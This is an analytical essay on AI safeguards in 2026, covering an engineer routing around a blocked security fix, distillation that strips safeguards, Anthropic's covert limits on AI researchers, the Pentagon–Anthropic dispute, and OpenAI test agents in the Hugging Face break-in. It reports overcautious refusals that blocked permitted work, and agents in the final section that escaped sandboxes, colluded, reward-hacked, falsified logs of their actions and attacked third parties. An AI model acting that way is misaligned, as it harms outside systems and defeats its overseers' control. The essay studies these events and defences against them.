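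### An engineer and his own product

By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November, a senior product engineer described in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) how he had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether his product had any security problems that were easy to fix. The agent found one that needed a one-line change, but a safeguard then stopped the work.

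The engineer looked up the Cyber Verification Program and objected to nearly everything in it. He would have to show identification, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention, and Anthropic might still refuse him permission to protect a service he controlled. Instead, he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model on European servers, to help him prove the flaw was real, fix it and check the repair.

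He overstates some of this. Organisations can keep an existing exemption from retention in the case already described. Anthropic cut its target for Defense Access from seven business days in October to two days by early December. His comparison with buying a kitchen knife without showing a passport is also weak, because a knife endangers only people within reach, while an agent can look for weak servers all over the world.

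His main complaint is sound, though. Anthropic tells customers that they don't need the programme for everyday secure development, and in October it explicitly included finding vulnerabilities in their own source code in that category. That is roughly what the engineer was doing. The filter may have made a mistake, or it may have reacted to an attempt to prove the flaw, since Anthropic restricts the validation of exploits. But a careful engineer wants that proof to confirm that the problem exists and that he has fixed it. Stopping the work after the agent has found the flaw also leaves the product no safer.

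The checks are easiest to pass for organisations that already have a security department. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm can show an accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such proof must meet other requirements, including having been in business for at least a year and employing two testers with professional certificates. These are reasonable signs of legitimacy, but a skilled newcomer may have none of them.

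### Attackers and open-weight models

The engineer points out that criminals don't apply for approval. They can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers make the same objection to Daybreak Blue and say its limits put them at a disadvantage.

OpenAI's account of the threat supports part of this objection. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, as saying that attackers use AI to improve phishing, write malware faster and evade detection. She adds that they "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". If she is right, filters on the most advanced models can't prevent much of the harm she describes. She names kinds of attack rather than particular incidents, so her statement is weak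 evidence of how often attacks succeed because of AI.

OpenAI instead concluded that defenders need better tools. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced a policy paper in April based on the idea that the same capabilities help defenders find flaws and attackers work at greater scale. In the paper, OpenAI proposes to widen access to defensive tools for "trusted actors across society". This is a good argument for approving many defenders quickly, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs an answer before he is approved.

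How much the filters achieve depends on how far behind open-weight models are. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed by six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result does not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

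A filter on a new model may therefore delay attackers by some months. The delay is useful if defenders spend those months using the model to find and repair flaws, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing, but a filter that also blocks defenders wastes most of the delay. The open-weight objection is weakest for exploits that only the newest models can write and strongest for ordinary tasks such as the engineer's repair, because a freely available model could already do those tasks and blocking them does little to hinder attackers.

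### Copying the skill without the safeguards

Open-weight developers can also shorten the delay by learning from the restricted models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes *distillation* as training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to replicate the other's abilities. Developers often do this legitimately to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. A rival can do it without permission by sending another developer's model many questions and training its own model on the answers.

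The copy gains some of the original model's skill, but not the classifiers or identity checks, which stay with the original developer. It may not learn to refuse either, because the rival can leave refused requests out of the training data. If the rival then publishes the weights, anyone can use the copied skill, including people Anthropic or OpenAI would have turned down.

Anthropic gave this as a reason to include distillation among the subjects that Fable's classifiers detect. When they flag an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the copier gets examples from a weaker model. The cyber filter also helps, because copiers can't collect exploits that it stops Fable from writing. But skill at attacking software depends heavily on skill at programming, which Fable offers to every customer, so a copied model could still gain some of the dangerous ability from harmless answers.

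Distillation also weakens the case for relying on keeping the weights secret. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that American developers have invested heavily in preventing theft of their weights, but someone copying a model through distillation needs only its responses. It adds that some people who do this use fraudulent credentials to get those responses.

People disagree about how much copying goes on. In June 2026 Anthropic told a US Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. American officials later claimed that the Chinese model Kimi K3 must have come from Fable 5. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts the claim about Kimi because Fable had been out only briefly and was offline for part of that time. He also rejects the word "theft", arguing that AI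 companies trained their own models on other people's writing and that training a model on another model's answers is similar.

Masnick may be right about the word, but a lawful copy would lack the original's filters too, so the risk remains either way. More relevantly, he argues that distilled models are likely to be weaker than the originals and to arrive later. That fits AISI's finding of a gap of months. Distillation therefore limits how long a safeguard is useful without making it pointless.

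### The limit on AI research

Anthropic also restricted what Fable would do for people who build AI models. This work is inoffensive and generally lawful, although using Claude to develop a competing model breaks Anthropic's terms of service. The launch announcement described only the classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Anthropic disclosed the restriction on AI development in the 319-page system card.

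Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original wording. The restriction applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were systems for a model's first and largest stage of training, infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, nearly all from fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

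Anthropic would have made Fable less effective instead of sending the request to Opus 4.8, using methods such as altering the user's prompt or steering the model's internal calculations. A researcher would have received a worse answer from Fable and could have taken it for the model's best. Anthropic had disclosed that it would do this to some people, but not to whom or when, so users would not have known when it happened to them.

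Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the day after the launch that Anthropic had reversed it. The company apologised and said it had hidden the limit so that it could release the model sooner. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives.

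That explanation is coherent, but it applies equally to the cybersecurity and biology filters, which Anthropic had made visible from the start even though the possible harm is much greater. Hidden limits also harm people they don't target. If a developer secretly weakens some answers, a programmer who gets a faulty one can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the developer caused it. That would be especially bad in security work, where someone may rely on the answer to fix a vulnerability.

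Under the system card revised on 11 June, flagged requests fall back to an Opus model and the user gets a notice, as with cybersecurity. Developers who connect their own software get a reason for the block. Anthropic kept the limit but changed how it applied it. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, even if some are commercial, and that its serious mistake was the secrecy.

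Whether the limit counts as a safeguard depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up AI development in general, and about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", but admits it is uncertain how severe these risks are. The company also calls the measures "competitive use safeguards" in a section heading of the system card, which is hard to reconcile with a purely protective purpose. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the reason for the rule was safety and how much was competition.

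The limit on AI research also differs from the cyber filters in that the Cyber Verification Program does not lift it. A penetration tester can answer Anthropic's objection by showing her identification and her client's permission, because the company objects only to attacks on people who haven't agreed to them. With AI research, Anthropic objects to the restricted work itself, so proof of good character would not answer the objection.

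## The Pentagon and Anthropic: lawful uses that a developer forbids

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Proof of identity and permission, which gets a penetration tester past Anthropic's cyber filters, could not settle the dispute, because Anthropic already knew its customer well and objected to the uses themselves. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One court has since struck down his decision under one statute, and another court has upheld it under the other.

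The safeguards in dispute were contract terms. A use is *lawful* if no law forbids it, and *acceptable* if the supplier's usage policy permits it. Suppliers often forbid lawful uses, as Anthropic does when it bars customers from using Claude to build a competing model, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. A government, unlike other customers, makes the law and decides, at least at first, what the law allows its own agencies to do. A contract that permits any lawful use therefore gives the government some control over its own limits.

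### From "woke AI" to "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not then see these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

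In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology he wanted to keep out. The order concerned the content of a model's answers on subjects such as race or history, not the uses a developer allows its customers.

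In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth rejected both models with ideological tuning and models whose usage policies restrict lawful military work, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Officials went on to describe Anthropic's limits in political terms. One called the company the most "ideological" of the AI developers, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Trump later called it a "radical left, woke company".

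The complaint about political slant is separate from the complaint about the ban on autonomous weapons. A buyer can test a model's answers for slant, while the ban is stated in the contract and has no effect on what the model says about history. Someone could easily want both a politically neutral model and a ban on its use in autonomous weapons. But Anthropic, like the Pentagon, connected the limits to values when it said that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values".

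### The February deadline

The Pentagon first asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions in autumn 2025, during talks about using Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording.

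The raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made the talks harder. The Pentagon had used Claude in the raid through the software firm Palantir, and a senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about this in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude in the raid.

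On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

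At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

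On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued four days later. The military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument was that suppliers should not decide how a country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the same argument in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that only officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the country wages war. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither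 can remove Amodei. If every supplier could set conditions, military options would depend on the opinions of several company boards, and people who like Anthropic's two conditions might dislike the next company's.

The department also argued that the limits made Claude unreliable in operations. A senior official told Axios that both bans had a considerable grey area, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses or have Claude block something unexpectedly. Missile defence is a plausible example, because a system may have only seconds to fire at an incoming missile, and it is debatable whether one that fires without a person's approval is a forbidden autonomous weapon. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call in real time to request an exception. They may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander with seconds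 to respond would not have time to call.

On CNBC in November, Michael extended the argument to the Pentagon's suppliers. He said Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, so the firms that build weapons can't rely on Claude. The limits he described are much wider than the two Anthropic insisted on keeping. He may have had its standard terms in mind, but Judge Lin found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the restrictions during the talks.

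### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended the weapons ban mainly on technical grounds. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described such a weapon as one in which Claude would identify a target, determine that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the strike. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. If Claude mistakes a bus for a troop carrier while analysing images for an officer, the officer has a chance to notice, but without the officer the mistake kills the passengers.

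Anthropic argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy some personal data, such as location records, from commercial brokers without a warrant. When people had to read these records, the time it took limited how many Americans an agency could follow. A model could combine the purchased records into a profile of almost everyone. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

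Better models would weaken Anthropic's case for the weapons ban, which depends on how often Claude makes mistakes, but strengthen its case for the surveillance ban, because a more capable model can be used to watch more people. The Pentagon could also test Anthropic's claim about reliability, while the surveillance ban reflects Anthropic's view about what the law should be.

The Pentagon's best reply is that Congress, not a software company, should fix outdated law. But declining to help with surveillance does not change the law or stop the government from finding another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. He also denied wanting a say in operations and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

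Moving to another supplier would have respected both the government's authority and Anthropic's right to refuse. But it would have been difficult, because other developers were "just behind" in specialised government uses, as the official who spoke to Axios conceded. Anthropic therefore had more influence than a vendor whose customer can leave at any time, which partly explains why Hegseth called its terms a veto.

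### Contract terms, refusals and blocks

The dispute involved three kinds of safeguard, which worked differently on Claude Gov than on the commercial version. Both sides spoke of Claude's "restrictions" as if they were one thing.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | Effect on a forbidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The full usage policy | Fewer limits, but both disputed bans | None when the user makes the request |
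| Refusals learned in training | Yes | Yes, in a model tailored to national security work | Claude may decline |
| Monitoring and technical blocks | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene | Can stop it on commercial Claude only |

The two bans existed only in the contract. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them through technology and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to monitor Americans, the contract would not have stopped her, and Anthropic would probably not have found out. A contract can still influence behaviour, since government lawyers and contractors usually try to comply, but it is a weak safeguard against a customer determined to ignore it.

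The refusals in the court record had little to do with either ban. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve this. According to PJ Media, a conservative news site, the appeal record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. These appear to be false positives. Claude had learned to be careful with such subjects when talking to the public, and the same caution hindered officials doing their jobs.

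The Pentagon's complaint about reliability is therefore stronger against trained refusals than against the two bans. Even if Anthropic had deleted both bans from the contract, its model could still have refused to help an analyst with an intercepted message about a bombing. Other developers also train their models to refuse, so changing supplier might not solve the problem.

Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government eventually dropped its claim that the company could. But Anthropic could train a future model to enforce its contract. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, but government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't check them as it would check hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*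 (2026).

Anthropic's short-lived plan to secretly limit Claude Fable 5 for some AI researchers later made this worry more plausible, because it showed that a developer with good intentions may consider hiding a limit from its users. Nothing suggests that Anthropic secretly limited Claude Gov, and the plan can't justify Hegseth's decision, which he had made three months earlier.

### OpenAI's agreement

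OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the action against Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said the deal protected the same limits. OpenAI published extracts of the contract, in which the Pentagon agreed not to let the company's models independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Critics objected that this restates rules the Pentagon already has to follow, some of which it writes itself. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the contract's limits.

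Even so, the weapons wording in OpenAI's contract restricts less than Anthropic's ban. Pentagon policy at the time called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but did not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could therefore build an autonomous weapon that complied with its policy without breaking its contract with OpenAI, while Anthropic's terms would have forbidden it.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's surveillance terms are closer. After criticism of the original text, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data. That addresses the gap in the law that worried Anthropic, though how much the ban covers depends on what counts as intentional.

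OpenAI also relied on technical measures. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and would keep control of its own safety systems. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in the deal as "safety theater". He had a commercial interest in that judgment, and it seems too harsh if OpenAI can see and block forbidden requests, because Anthropic could do neither on Claude Gov. But a classifier can recognise a request to track one person more easily than it can tell whether a thousand ordinary database searches amount to mass surveillance. Only extracts of the contract are public, so outsiders can't say which company's arrangement would prevent forbidden uses more reliably.

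### Judge Lin's ruling

The California case concerned Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the designation under a law known as section 3252. Congress passed that law in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. Under the law, a supply-chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it.

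Lin had blocked the measures provisionally in March. On 27 August 2026 she ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds, each sufficient by itself, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. It had also in effect barred the company permanently from federal work without the notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. Finally, she found that Hegseth had acted arbitrarily and exceeded his powers under section 3252. Anthropic was not an adversary as the law defines the term, and section 3252 did not let him order every military contractor to stop dealing with it.

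The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued only that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, had kept negotiating with it after the designation, and had later discussed using its cybersecurity model Mythos. She concluded that they wanted "to make a public example" of the company for its "arrogance". Michael's memo is strong evidence for this, because he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, and a company's interviews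 have no bearing on whether its software works.

Lin made the suspension of the measures permanent, but she rejected a separate claim that they violated the separation of powers. She also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so her ruling does not require it to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

### The appeals court's ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation directly in the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth had made it under section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

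On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or control how it works. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks is manipulation in this sense, whatever the developer's motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

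The judges relied on the earlier refusals and on the dispute over the overseas operation. Katsas wrote, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". On that reasoning, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". This connects the contract with the model's behaviour, but there is little evidence that Anthropic was willing to enforce the contract in this way. The known refusals concerned other subjects, and Anthropic had helped to resolve them, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

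The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI policy. It considered the process fair because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let it respond afterward. Section 4713 allows an agency to delay notice when national security is urgently at stake.

Henderson argued that Congress was targeting threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. In her view, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show what kind of manipulation Congress meant. She warned that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

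The words "any person" support the majority, since Congress could have written "an adversary" as it had in section 3252. But the majority reads "manipulate" too broadly. Every major developer trains its models to decline some requests, including requests for help with biological weapons. If such training is manipulation, Hegseth could designate almost any AI supplier whose limits he considered a danger to operations.

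| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does good faith protect the supplier? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chain upheld |

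The difference between the statutes explains why the courts ruled differently on the designations, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. They disagreed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which went much further than keeping Claude out of military systems. The narrower exclusion looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism also came at the same time, so a court could reasonably find evidence that the government was responding to either one.

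### The request for a rehearing

The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for the department. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and lets those contractors use Claude in their other work. In *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, National Law Review reported no further action in the California case after her permanent injunction.

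On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court (*en banc*). According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Trump administration opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. That claim is hard to accept because two courts have disagreed about whether the government was punishing a company for its opinions.

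Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. On the same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out "war activities", supply-chain work and whatever Anthropic refuses to do, but his answer did not exclude other uses.

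## The Hugging Face break-in: unauthorised actions by the AI system itself

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this, whereas the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about what a customer may tell an AI system to do.

### The break-in

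OpenAI tests how well its models can attack software so it can decide which safeguards they need. It ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. The break-in happened during a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Between 10 and 12 July, they used login details they had found exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, but some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

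Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and by then the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never took part.

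### Why the agents did it

ExploitGym contained tasks that probably had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without exploiting the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check their method.

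OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents spent days breaking into other systems without improving their scores. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. Either way, they were cheating on a test. Developers call it *reward hacking* when a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it.

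The reasoning that OpenAI published in August contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party and that "this is arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems, then treated the word "GO" from a fellow agent as permission. Some agents read the message board and declined to join. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who had helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may be right about its aim.

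A model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect what determines its behaviour, but these passages make it unlikely that the agents simply mistook Hugging Face for part of the test.

### Why rules on speech and requests fail here

OpenAI's instructions were legitimate. A developer should find out whether its model can exploit software, and the programs OpenAI told the agents to attack existed only for the test. A filter on requests could only have blocked the whole test or let it run. Checking the user's identity would not have helped either, because the user was OpenAI.

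A content restriction would have had even less to block, because the agents mostly exchanged technical notes. One agent proposed sending a dataset's owner a single "polite email" to ask for access. A filter for offensive language would not have flagged the email, but another agent objected that sending it would amount to manipulating a real person.

The harm depended on whose system the agents attacked. A command that is a correct answer inside the sandbox is a break-in when run on Hugging Face's server. As with the bookkeeping agent and the supplier's password, the command's wording alone may not show whether it is a break-in.

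A classifier can still help if it checks an agent's actions against the task. OpenAI later ran its automatic action reviewer on records of the incident and found it would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. In a separate test, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. OpenAI designed that test after the incident, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of unauthorised action.

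### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

*Alignment* means training a model to act as people intend, and it is the only layer that changes what a model tries to do. In August, OpenAI described the purpose of alignment as reducing "the likelihood of harmful or unauthorized actions". Since the break-in, OpenAI has been training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stay within their original permissions even when they find exposed passwords. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company also recommends penalising models that exploit their testing environments.

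*Sandboxing* restricts what a model can reach, which limits the damage if alignment fails. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had shown it can't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. The company has since put several barriers around its frontier training environments and cut them off from the live internet.

*Blocking safeguards* stop a request or an action before it takes effect. They can guard against misuse, as when a classifier prevents a chatbot from writing an exploit for a thief, and against unauthorised actions, as when a reviewer stops an agent from entering a system outside its task.

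*Monitoring* finds problems the other layers missed, so people can intervene. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on the July test. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company later replayed the incident with its expanded system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

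The replay was probably easier to catch than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. An event on 20 September is better evidence of how well the monitors work. During training, a model got past its sandbox's network restriction and reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

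OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages. During research, a model can work in a closed environment, so sandboxing is the main safeguard. Once employees use the model, they may let it read their messages, change code and browse the internet. A sandbox that allows all this restricts the model much less, and OpenAI says it then depends more on alignment, system-level protections and monitoring. After public release, it also has to deal with customers who want to misuse the model.

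Several layers of safeguards can greatly reduce the risk if they fail independently. For example, suppose an agent attempts a break-in once in 1,000 runs, blocking safeguards stop 95% of attempts, and monitoring catches 90% of the rest in time. Five runs in a million would end in a break-in. But the failures may be connected, because an agent that can both escape a sandbox and mislead a monitor defeats two layers. METR found that the July agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications.

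Monitoring also requires somebody to act on alerts. An OpenAI team had noticed the message-board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant those findings were. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

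### Testing whether agents stay in scope

A security test has a *scope*, the set of systems the tester may attack. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers through Daybreak, to stay within the scope researchers set. OpenAI checked this with a *honeypot*, a deliberately tempting target that the agent may not attack. The UK's AISI had tested the more general GPT-6 Astra for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install.

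| Test | Model | Runs with an out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 5.51% |
| OpenAI's honeypot | GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% |
| OpenAI's honeypot | GPT-6 Cyber with added safety instructions | 0% |
| AISI's simulation | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| AISI's simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| AISI's simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The honeypot figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) and, for the older model, from Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. They are good evidence that GPT-6 Cyber resists this temptation much better than its predecessor did, but weaker evidence of how it would behave under the conditions of July, when agents worked for days on impossible tasks and urged one another on. OpenAI also designed the test, trained the model and reported the results.

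A low rate can still produce many incidents if a company runs enough agents. Cutting the rate from 5.51% to 0.07% would reduce the number of out-of-scope attacks in 20,000 runs from about 1,100 to about 14. Even 14 could matter, because in July a few agents' discoveries spread to hundreds of others.

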